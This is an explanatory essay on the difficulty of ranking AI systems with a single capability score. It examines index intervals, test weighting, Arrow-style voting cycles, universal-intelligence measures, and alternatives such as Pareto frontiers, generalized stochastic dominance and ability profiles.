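| Intelligence Index | 10 points | 10 more percentage points on every test, or 40 more in one category |
| Elo rating | 10 points | Winning 51.4% of comparisons instead of 50% |
| Time horizon | 10 minutes | Three times the horizon for a system at 5 minutes, but only 3% more for one at 5 hours |

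It is less clear whether equal gaps in score represent equal differences in capability. Epoch says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the ECI's formula, a ten-point rise multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark (the share right divided by the share wrong) by the same factor wherever the system starts. That factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI. But a different formula would make different gaps equal.

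### The "no good y-axis" objection

Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. Claims that progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger leap than another, make sense only on a scale where each unit represents the same amount of capability. For example, in the data Lewis used, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Taking logarithms avoids that absurd conclusion, but it also turns exponential growth into a straight line, and we can't determine from the measurements which version represents capability itself.

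The intervals between ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve that its designers chose. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variance against 86.4% for the S-curve. Unlike the S-curve, the straight line treats a rise from 50% to 55% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 90% to 95%. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because both curves would give a similar broad picture of progress.

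Lewis is more worried by the assumption that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, from chess puzzles to software repair. If that assumption is wrong, the scores could still rank systems but would no longer establish how far apart they are. A changing mix of benchmarks could also distort the trend. Epoch found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in the same period, so part of the acceleration might come from testing what the new models were best at, though Lewis calls his evidence for this far from conclusive.

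Even if an index measured differences in benchmark performance perfectly, equal differences in performance might not mean equal differences in capability. If one person answers six questions correctly on a mathematics test and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not necessarily 50% better.

The intervals between scores can still be useful if they predict something outside the index. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the others. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. When the ECI was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a ten-point gain meant tasks about four times as long. People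 came to trust temperature scales in a similar way, as physicists found laws that connected them with other quantities.

This reply gives ten points a limited practical meaning for software tasks. Capability and time horizons both rose over the years, so they would correlate highly even if the relationship were not quite a straight line. METR's results are also now one of the ECI's 59 inputs, so agreement between the current ECI and time horizons is no longer fully independent evidence.

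A second reply is that different measures show the same change in speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in the ECI, the logarithm of time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML. Lewis answers that the first three could be distorted in the same way, because each combines easier tests with newer ones that separate reasoning models more sharply. Epoch suggests that WeirdML differs because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and notes that there is little WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Epoch also cautions that the other three measures mostly test mathematics and programming.

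The two replies support using an index to follow progress in those fields over several years much more than they support using it to compare the sizes of two individual steps. Ho and colleagues' scale makes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (about 1 unit) larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (about 0.6), while many users had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suspect that sparse early data or the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may explain the difference. Lewis considers the intervals artefacts of the modelling assumptions and thinks the scores cannot show which step was really larger.

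An index can still rank systems, because stretching or squeezing its scale doesn't change their order. But the order can change with the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the ECI, even though the systems' answers would be the same.

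## Is there a correct way to weigh the tests against one another?

No known set of weights is correct for every purpose. When each of two systems beats the other on some tests, the weights determine which one ranks higher, and the scores give no basis for choosing the weights. Every index has weights, though in some, such as the ECI, they are implicit in a fitted formula. Some researchers try to avoid the problem by treating each test's ranking of the systems as a vote, and others try to derive the weights from the theory of computation or from what people pay for work. Each method depends on a further choice that people can reasonably dispute.

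### Where the winner changes

Ash, one of the invented systems from earlier, scores 80 at mathematics and 60 at office work. Cedar scores 50 and 85. If office work gets a share w of the weight and mathematics gets the rest, their averages are:

Ash: 80(1 − w) + 60w = 80 − 20w

Cedar: 50(1 − w) + 85w = 50 + 35w

Ash and Cedar tie when the weight on office work, w, is 30/55, or about 54.5%. Ash ranks higher if w is below that, and Cedar does if it is above.

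With any number of tests, we can compare A with B by multiplying A's lead on each test by that test's weight and adding the products, counting a deficit as a negative lead. If A dominates B, no product is negative and at least one is positive, so A ranks higher under every set of positive weights. If the two are incomparable, at least one product is positive and at least one is negative, so either system can rank higher if the tests it wins get enough weight. With twelve tests that correlate at 0.79, about 58% of pairs are incomparable.

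For some of those pairs, only extreme weights change the winner. If system A leads system B by 10 points on eleven tests and trails by 1 point on the twelfth, B ranks higher only if the twelfth test gets more than about 91% of the total weight.

Even equal weights can favor one system, depending on how each test is scored. With equal weights, Ash beats Cedar by 70 to 67.5. Suppose the evaluators switch to a harder mathematics test, on which both systems score half as much as before, 40 for Ash and 25 for Cedar. Cedar now beats Ash by 55 to 50, although neither the systems nor the weights have changed.

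A common remedy is to divide the scores on each test by their standard deviation, so that every test has the same spread. But the spread depends on which systems took the test. Among Ash, Birch and Cedar, Ash leads Cedar by 2.4 standard deviations at mathematics and Cedar leads Ash by 2.1 at office work, which puts Ash ahead overall. Adding a fourth system, Larch, which scores 10 at mathematics and 70 at office work, more than doubles the spread in mathematics because its score there is so low. Ash's lead shrinks to 1.1 standard deviations while Cedar's grows to 2.4, so Cedar moves ahead. Including Larch reverses the order of Ash and Cedar, even though Cedar scores higher than Larch on both tests and nobody choosing a system on these tests would pick Larch.

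### Tests as voters

The problem of units disappears if we ignore the scores and keep only the order in which each test places the systems. We can then treat each test as a voter and each system as a candidate. The simplest rule is majority voting, which ranks A above B if A does better on more of the tests. But this rule can produce a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for elections in 1785.

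Elm, Fir and Hazel, the invented systems that formed a circular order when we ignored small reversals, also form one here.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Elm | Hazel | Fir |
| Coding | Fir | Elm | Hazel |
| Office work | Hazel | Fir | Elm |

Elm beats Hazel on two of the three tests, Hazel beats Fir on two, and Fir beats Elm on two. This circle runs in the opposite direction to the earlier one, so the two methods disagree about every pair.

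In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restated his theorem for benchmarks. With at least three tests and three models, no rule that uses only the order on each test can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the tests' results are.
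- If one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two, and not on any other model.
- No single test always decides the ranking.

A simpler version of the theorem, for a rule that treats all three tests alike and all systems alike, has a short proof. Every comparison between Elm, Fir and Hazel is a two-to-one split, so the rule must treat all three comparisons in the same way. Following the majority produces a cycle, and following the minority reverses it, so the rule can avoid a cycle only by calling every two-to-one split a tie.

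Calling two systems tied whenever each beats the other on at least one test doesn't produce a consistent ranking either. Suppose A beats B on all three tests, while C ranks above both on the first test, between them on the second and below both on the third. A and C each beat the other on at least one test, so they tie, and so do C and B. A and B should then tie too, but A has to rank higher because it beat B on every test. Arrow's full theorem shows that treating the tests unequally doesn't solve the problem, unless one test alone determines the ranking.

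A weighted average of raw scores isn't subject to the theorem, because it uses the size of each lead as well as the order. It never produces a cycle, and adding another system can't change the order of the first two. But someone has to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another.

### Cycles among real models

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in published results for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their main example uses the formal logic subject, with accuracy, running time and length of output as the three voters.

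| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A majority vote among the three measures therefore ranks the models in a cycle. Giving some measures more votes wouldn't help much, because any two can still outvote the third unless one has at least half of the votes.

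Two of these three measures are speed and length, which most people wouldn't count as capabilities, so the example shows a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency more than a conflict between abilities. The length measure is also nearly meaningless here, because the answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on length by only about a sixth of a character per answer. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so we can't infer from the result how often today's leading systems would form cycles.

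Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That figure overstates how common cycles are, because they searched every combination of three measures out of six and three models with complete results, which gave each subject roughly 30,000 chances to produce a cycle. In a more systematic check, they ranked 83 groups of models on every subject by accuracy, time and length. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 81% of those cases.

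Cycles become more common as the number of models grows. For sets of three measures, majority voting ranked three models without a cycle 98% of the time and nine models 80% of the time. If each measure had ranked the models at random, these figures would have been 94% and 14%. The measures therefore agree far more than they would by chance, but not enough to rule out cycles when ranking many models.

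### Patterns that prevent cycles

Arrow's theorem assumes a rule that must work for every possible set of results, but real tests don't produce every possible set. Gordienko and colleagues examined three patterns in which majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, though for the first two described here this holds only with an odd number of measures.

In a "single-peaked" pattern, the models can be arranged along a line so that, on each measure, performance falls steadily in either direction from the best model. On questions about human ageing, for example, the line runs from a November 2023 version of GPT-4, through a June 2023 version, to GPT-3.5. The November version does best on accuracy, the June version on length, and GPT-3.5 on speed. The June version wins a majority vote among the measures because it beats the November version on speed and length, and GPT-3.5 on accuracy and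 length.

A cycle can't form here because the model that ranks first on the middle measure beats every rival on a majority of measures. Any rival lies to one side of that model on the line, and so ranks below it on the middle measure and on every measure whose top model lies on the other side. In this example the line runs from more accurate models to faster ones, and neither end is better in every way, so the line isn't a scale of capability.

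In a "group-separable" pattern, any set of models can be divided into two groups so that every measure ranks all of one group above all of the other, though measures may differ on which group ranks higher. In the strictest pattern, any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

How often these patterns occur depends heavily on which measures get a vote. This table gives the results for sets of three.

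| Measures | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 40% | 81% |

The nearly perfect results in the first two rows are less encouraging than they look because the accuracy measures are nearly copies of one another. They differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they accept around the right answer. Two such measures can outvote anything else, so accuracy determines almost every comparison. Adding several similar coding benchmarks to an index could make its majority ranking consistent in the same way, because coding results would determine the ranking.

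### When another model changes the order

Many leaderboards avoid cycles by averaging each model's position across the tests, or by counting how often it beats a randomly chosen rival. These rules always give a ranking, but adding a model can change the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each MMLU subject, ranked them by their average position on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, the addition reversed the order of at least one of the 105 pairs among the original 15.

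In high school world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 other models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore moved Claude 3 Opus down one place on speed but didn't move GPT-3.5.

Two years earlier, Zhang and Hardt had measured how easily such changes could reorder the models on 18 existing benchmarks. Eleven benchmarks ranked models by how often they won, and to these the researchers added weaker models to see how far the order at the top could change. The other seven averaged scores, and for these they calculated what would happen if some of the answers in each test's key were replaced with random ones. If half of a test's key is random, every gap between models on that test shrinks by about half, which has the same effect as halving the test's weight.

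Rankings were less stable on benchmarks whose tests disagreed more. Among the benchmarks that averaged scores, the correlation between disagreement and the share of pairs of models that could change order was 0.96. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six quite different tests, was one of the least stable. The researchers could reverse 54% of the pairs among its top 100 models by choosing the worst possible mixture of random answers. They could reverse only 11% on GLUE, a collection of more similar language tests.

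These are worst cases, and the method allowed one test to count at least 100 times as much as another. When no test could count more than twice as much as any other, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. But one model could still move by 45% of the length of the table, so even moderate disagreement about weights can greatly change an individual model's rank.

Zhang and Hardt's trade-off follows from the general result about dominance. If all the tests rank the models in the same order, no positive weights can change that order. The more the tests disagree, the fewer pairs of models keep the same order under all weights. A developer could make a benchmark perfectly stable by repeating one test many times, but the ranking would then reflect only that test.

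### Consistent models and specialists

Average positions also favour one kind of profile over another. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) studied TabArena, which compares 27 models on 51 datasets. These models learn from the rows of a table to predict the missing values in one of its columns.

The researchers added an imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset. It ranked first overall, by both average position and Elo rating, because every real model did badly enough on some datasets to have a worse average. Another imaginary model came first or last on each dataset. Even when it came first on more than half, it missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five main measures.

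Both results are arithmetically correct. Someone who needs one model for datasets they haven't seen yet may well prefer one that reliably comes sixth to one that does very well on some datasets and very badly on others. But someone who can try several models on each dataset and keep the best would have no use for a model that always comes sixth. Tschalzev and colleagues found that nine of the 27 real models were each significantly better than all the others on at least one dataset. RealMLP, which led the table when TabArena was launched, wasn't one of them. It matched the best performance on only two datasets, and ranked high mainly because it rarely did badly.

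### Universal intelligence

Rather than choosing tests and weights by hand, we could try to include every possible task and derive the weights from a general principle. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the best-known measure of this kind. They consider an agent, which is anything that takes actions, and an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess and a repeated bet on two coins are both environments. The agent's intelligence is:

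Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided its total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

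There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. This weighting rewards agents that make the simpler guess.

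Under this measure, a specialized system such as the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complicated environment and so contributes little to the sum. A program that only remembers which actions have worked well in the past would score higher, because doing so helps at least a little in a huge number of simple environments.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of everything. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition rather than a practical test. A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The formula therefore requires a "reference machine", an idealized computer that fixes the language.

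Changing the reference machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines' languages. This matters here, though it is negligible for many purposes, because an environment's weight halves with each added bit of complexity. A 100-bit translator could change the weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

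*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. (Hutter is a co-author of both papers.) Suppose a reference machine interprets nearly every program as a description of the same environment, which gives the maximum reward forever if the agent's first action is the approved one, and no reward otherwise. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, an agent that happens to start with the approved action scores above 0.999. Any other agent scores below 0.001, however well it does in all the other environments.

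With similar constructions, Leike and Hutter proved that any strategy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. They also proved that AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score on one machine, can come close to the lowest possible score on another. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard describes a related result he published in 2009, that for any environment there is a reference machine to suit it.

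Dominance also can't rank agents when every environment is included. If two agents ever act differently after the same events, some environment reproduces those events and then rewards only the first agent's choice, and another rewards only the second's. Each agent therefore beats the other somewhere. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so any ranking of them comes entirely from the weights. This is the extreme case of the pattern we saw with benchmarks, where dominance became rarer as the number of tests grew.

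### Is there a natural reference machine?

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are contrived, but point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine to use instead. One idea is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. Markus Müller looked for a stable way to weight all machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that none exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, arguing that any class of machines with desirable properties for learning must exclude those that allow arbitrary weights.

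Even if one machine were the natural choice, it would still be unclear whether simple environments deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify their definition. Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it doesn't follow that success at simple tasks matters more. Someone choosing a system to schedule hospital appointments has little reason to care how it performs in thousands of tiny games.

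Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, instead uses a language model as the reference machine. In his test, systems have to continue a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia". The difficulty of a question depends on how many bits it takes to describe the pattern and how much text the model has to generate to carry out the description. Words that are more likely under the model take fewer bits. A language model can use the short description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" because it has learned geography from its training text, whereas a program for a bare-bones computer would have to contain the whole list.

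Across twelve AI models, results on the test correlated with the ECI at 0.76, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The test still depends on a choice of machine, but it uses one that reflects human culture instead of an arbitrary one, which is sensible if we want to measure abilities that matter to people. It also measures the difficulty of only one kind of problem, and doesn't settle how much weight that kind should get relative to coding or office work.

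### Weighting by paid work

Economists compare unlike goods by their prices, and we could weigh tasks in the same way. Each task would count in proportion to what people spend on having it done. These weights would have a clear advantage over ones an evaluator makes up, because wages reflect what many employers are willing to pay.

Some benchmarks already use prices as weights. SWE-Lancer, for example, can score a system by the money its successful programming jobs would have earned. Payments range from $50 for fixing a small fault to $32,000 for building a feature, so the largest job counts as much as 640 of the smallest. A system's total can therefore depend heavily on a few expensive jobs.

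OpenAI's GDPval uses wages differently, to help choose which occupations to include. It covers occupations with large total wages in each of the sectors that contribute most to the US economy, leaving out occupations that consist mainly of physical work. The full benchmark has 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations, regardless of the occupation's total wages.

The same bookkeeping earns far more in Switzerland than in Vietnam, so weighting tests by Swiss wages and by Vietnamese wages could rank two systems in opposite orders. Prices also depend on who has money to spend, which gives more weight to the needs of wealthy customers. Much valuable work, such as looking after one's own children, is unpaid and would count for nothing unless someone estimated a price for it.

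AI itself can change the prices. Suppose a country's employers spend $80 billion a year on coding and $20 billion on office work. Ash scores 70 at coding and 60 at office work, while Cedar scores 60 and 85. Weighted by spending, Ash leads by 68 to 65. Then AI systems make coding so cheap that spending on it falls to $40 billion. Neither system has changed, but coding now carries less weight, so Cedar leads by 68.3 to 66.7. If cheaper coding led employers to buy much more of it, spending on it might rise instead, and Ash's lead would grow. Evaluators could avoid these shifts by fixing prices at an earlier date, but they would have to choose the date, and the weights would gradually stop matching the work that people pay for.

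Weighting tests by what people are paid for the work suits some decisions. A company choosing one system for its staff can base the weights on its own payroll, because it knows which tasks it needs and what they cost. The same weights would be useless to a government that wants to know whether a system could help someone build a biological weapon. That ability has no market wage, and it matters because of the harm it could do.

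## How can systems be compared without a single score?

A comparison can be useful without ranking every pair of systems. It can produce a shortlist, a partial ranking, several rankings for different kinds of use, or a profile that predicts which tasks a system can do. Researchers have developed a method for each. None of these methods requires agreed weights, but each leaves some of the decision to the user.

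### Pareto frontiers

The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates. Ash and Cedar form the frontier of the invented systems from earlier, because Ash dominates Birch. The system with the highest weighted average is on the frontier whatever positive weights a user gives the tests, so the frontier works as a shortlist.

In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) developed a procedure for finding the frontier from human votes. Their slightly looser definition drops a model only if another beats it in every category. Birch would stay on their frontier because it ties with Ash at office work. They argue that someone who cares only about office work has no reason to reject Birch for its performance, and could choose between the two on price.

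The procedure needs votes comparing pairs of models, sorted by type of request. A model's score in a category is its average win rate against all the others. In each round, the procedure collects more votes on every undecided model in every category, against randomly chosen opponents. It then accepts or rejects the models whose status is clear, so later votes go to the close cases.

Shan and colleagues tried this on votes collected up to July 2025 by Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. When the categories were code, mathematics and instruction-following, three of the 35 models were on the frontier: Gemini 2.5 Pro, a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, and a preview of Grok 3. When general requests replaced instruction-following, only Gemini remained, so it must have beaten the other 34 models in code, mathematics and general requests. ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 were on the first frontier because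 they at least matched Gemini at following instructions.

They also ran the procedure on all five text categories and on two other collections of votes.

| Type of request | Models | Categories | On the frontier | Average number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 35 | 5 | 3 | 86.8 million |
| Web search | 8 | 9 | 5 | 124.3 million |
| Images | 12 | 8 | 3 | 8.8 million |

No website had collected that many votes, so the researchers drew repeatedly from the 73,135 usable votes in the text collection, using each more than a thousand times on average. Procedures that spread their comparisons evenly over the models needed between 1.4 and 26 billion votes. So many were needed because the smallest gap to be detected in the text data was about 0.44 percentage points of average win rate, and halving a gap roughly quadruples the votes needed to detect it.

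Resampling the same votes adds no information about what people prefer. The text collection averages about 840 votes per model in each category, so a win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, four times the smallest gap. This makes it uncertain exactly which models belong on the frontier. Membership also depends on how ties and "both bad" votes are counted. The main analysis left these out, though they made up 27.5% of the text votes. Counting each as half a win for each side added a fourth model, MiniMax-M1, to the frontier. A third treatment added MiniMax-M1 and removed ChatGPT-4o.

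Even a perfectly measured frontier doesn't show which of its models to choose, or how far ahead they are. A model that comes a close second to the same other model in every category is not on the frontier, even though a model that is best at one thing and worst at everything else is. The runner-up might be the better purchase if it costs half as much.

### Generalized stochastic dominance

Generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) can rank some pairs of systems that ordinary dominance can't. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* for comparing classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. The analyst supplies each program's results on several criteria for many data sets, and specifies on which criteria the size of a difference between scores is meaningful and on which only the order is.

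The method then compares programs under every admissible way to turn a set of results into one number. A scoring is admissible if it always gives a higher number to results that are better on some criteria and no worse on the rest, and if it reflects the size of differences wherever size is meaningful. Program A ranks above program B only if A's average is at least as high under every admissible scoring, and higher under at least one. There are usually infinitely many such scorings, but a standard optimization method can find the one that favors B most. If A's average is at least as high as B's under that scoring, it is at least as high under all the others.

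*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that compares three classifiers on accuracy and training speed.

| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75%, slow | 85%, fast | 91%, fast | 96%, slow |
| B | 99%, slow | 91%, fast | 85%, fast | 75%, slow |

B does better on the first two data sets and A on the last two, so neither dominates the other in the ordinary sense. But three of their four results are the same, in a different order: 91% and fast, 85% and fast, and 75% and slow. The remaining result is slow for both, with 99% for B and 96% for A, so every admissible scoring gives B the higher average.

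This reasoning assumes that the data sets are interchangeable samples of future work, so someone whose data all resembled data set 4 should still choose A. For general users, though, it addresses the earlier problem that a much better system will still miss some question that a weaker one gets right. GSD can still rank the better system higher despite such reversals if the questions are samples from one pool.

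GSD can't settle trade-offs between different abilities. Suppose the criteria are mathematics, coding and office work, and each point on a test counts the same as any other point on that test. The admissible scorings are then the weighted averages of the three test scores with positive weights. Some of these averages rank Ash above Cedar and others do the reverse, so GSD leaves the pair unranked.

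The systems that no other system beats in this way form the "GSD-front", and Jansen and colleagues proved that it is never larger than the Pareto frontier. They also developed a statistical test for whether a system belongs on it. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare human writing with five methods for choosing each next word from a language model's predictions. Each of 50 prompts had six continuations, one by a person and five by the small model Qwen 2.5 7B. The criteria were an automatic quality score and ratings from two of the researchers, who didn't know where each text came from.

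None of the five methods dominated the human writing at the usual 5% significance level. The study required rating only 300 texts, but the result is fragile, since it holds if one of the 50 prompts came from an unrelated source but not if two did. The result is also modest because a text source stays on the front if even one admissible scoring favors it over each rival, so the human writing could be on the front without being better than any of the five methods.

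### Several rankings instead of one

People may disagree about which answers are better because they use AI for different things or in different languages. A single ranking then averages their preferences and may suit few of them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single ranking with a small "portfolio" of rankings.

The study used Arena data with 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models, in 116 languages. It fitted one global Bradley–Terry ranking and separate rankings for groups of votes defined by language, language family, type of task, or a combination of these. Groups with fewer than 50 votes were left out. This produced 389 candidate rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winner at least a chosen probability of winning. One of the study's selection methods starts with the ranking that covers the most votes,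 then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most votes not yet covered.

Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters". All the calculations ran on a laptop and needed no new votes.

The coverage figures don't support that conclusion. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, even if nobody said in advance which ranking applies. Five random orderings of the models, all stated with great confidence, would each rank the winner above the loser half the time. Together they would cover 1 − (1/2)^5 of the votes, or about 97%.

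The choice of rankings suggests the same problem. At a 65% probability threshold, the method chose rankings from Thai votes, Dutch votes on creativity, Japanese votes on mathematics, Arabic votes on code and Romanian votes on specialist knowledge. An English-speaking programmer would not know which to follow. Rankings from small groups also tend to be overconfident, because a few dozen votes can place models far apart by chance. The researchers also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings.

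The global ranking's low coverage is also a less serious flaw than it seems. If two models are about equally good, an accurate forecast gives each about a 50% chance of winning, which is too low to cover either outcome at a 65% threshold. Arena often matches models of similar rank, which makes such cases more common.

Moondra and colleagues also chose portfolios of models. Their six-model portfolios covered 39% or 61% of votes, depending on the selection method, while the top six models from the global ranking covered 21%. But each voter had compared only two models, so the researchers used the 389 rankings to infer what the voter would have thought of the others. Any overconfidence in those rankings therefore also affects the coverage figures.

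People who speak different languages may need different rankings. Grok 4 ranked third globally but last of 52 systems in votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. That difference could matter to a company with Arabic-speaking customers, or it could just be the result of too few votes. A better test would choose a ranking using only the language and task, then check how well it predicts votes that weren't used to fit it.

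### Ability profiles on fixed scales

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates tasks as well as systems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a task demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+".

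GPT-4o used written descriptions of each level to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's success rate generally falls as the demand on a scale rises, and its ability score for that scale summarizes this relationship.

The simplest example uses four scales. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the system reaches only level 2. Its surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for this shortfall. The system's ability profile therefore predicts the failure and gives a reason for it.

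To make more accurate predictions, the researchers train a separate program for each model that estimates its chance of success from a question's ratings. They measure accuracy by pairing questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and checking how often the program gives the correctly answered question a higher chance of success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The ADeLe Team reports these scores for the 15 models.

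| Questions | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Accuracy falls only slightly on unfamiliar tasks, where a benchmark average is little help. Zhou and colleagues found that their method also beat programs that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Still, with an average of 0.80, the program puts about one in five such pairs of questions in the wrong order.

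Another advantage of the scales over a fitted index such as the ECI is that adding other models doesn't change a model's profile, which depends only on its own results and the ratings of the questions. The ratings also help show what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team examined 14 benchmarks and found that nine didn't adequately measure any of the abilities their designers said they tested.

Profiling a new model means running it on the rated questions, although Zhou and colleagues got consistent results from a much smaller selection. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions so that evaluation takes less computation.

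People chose the 18 scales, and a different group might have divided ability differently. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice matters little if researchers check which scales predict success and keep those. That is a reasonable test of usefulness, but several sets of scales could pass it, so it doesn't show that these 18 are the real components of ability. The published profiles are also old, since the strongest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. The team says the scales need updating for the more powerful models and agents released since.

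Two profiles can be incomparable, just as two lists of benchmark scores can. ADeLe can estimate which system is more likely to succeed at a particular task, but not which is more capable overall.

### Decisions that need one answer

Buyers and regulators need to know only how systems perform on the tasks their decision concerns. They may object that they can't act on a shortlist or a profile, because a company usually has to sign one contract and a regulator has to decide whether a rule applies. But they can make either decision without an overall score.

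Suppose a company will use a system for mathematics and office work. As we saw earlier, Ash has the higher weighted average as long as office work gets less than about 54.5% of the weight. If the company expects office work to be between 20% and 40% of its use, Ash leads by 8 to 19 points, so the company doesn't need an exact figure. If it expects between 40% and 70%, either system could lead, and the company needs a better forecast of that share. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks designed for this kind of use, which keep the results on each criterion separate and let users compare models under their own weights.

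Jansen and colleagues generally oppose combining criteria into one number, but they make an exception when the problem supplies a way to combine them. A company's payroll or workload can do that. Other decisions don't require a ranking. A bank that wants a system to approve refunds needs to know whether the system makes few enough mistakes, and it doesn't matter whether another system is better at chemistry. A large organization can use one system for coding and another for office work, though each extra supplier adds contracts and security checks.

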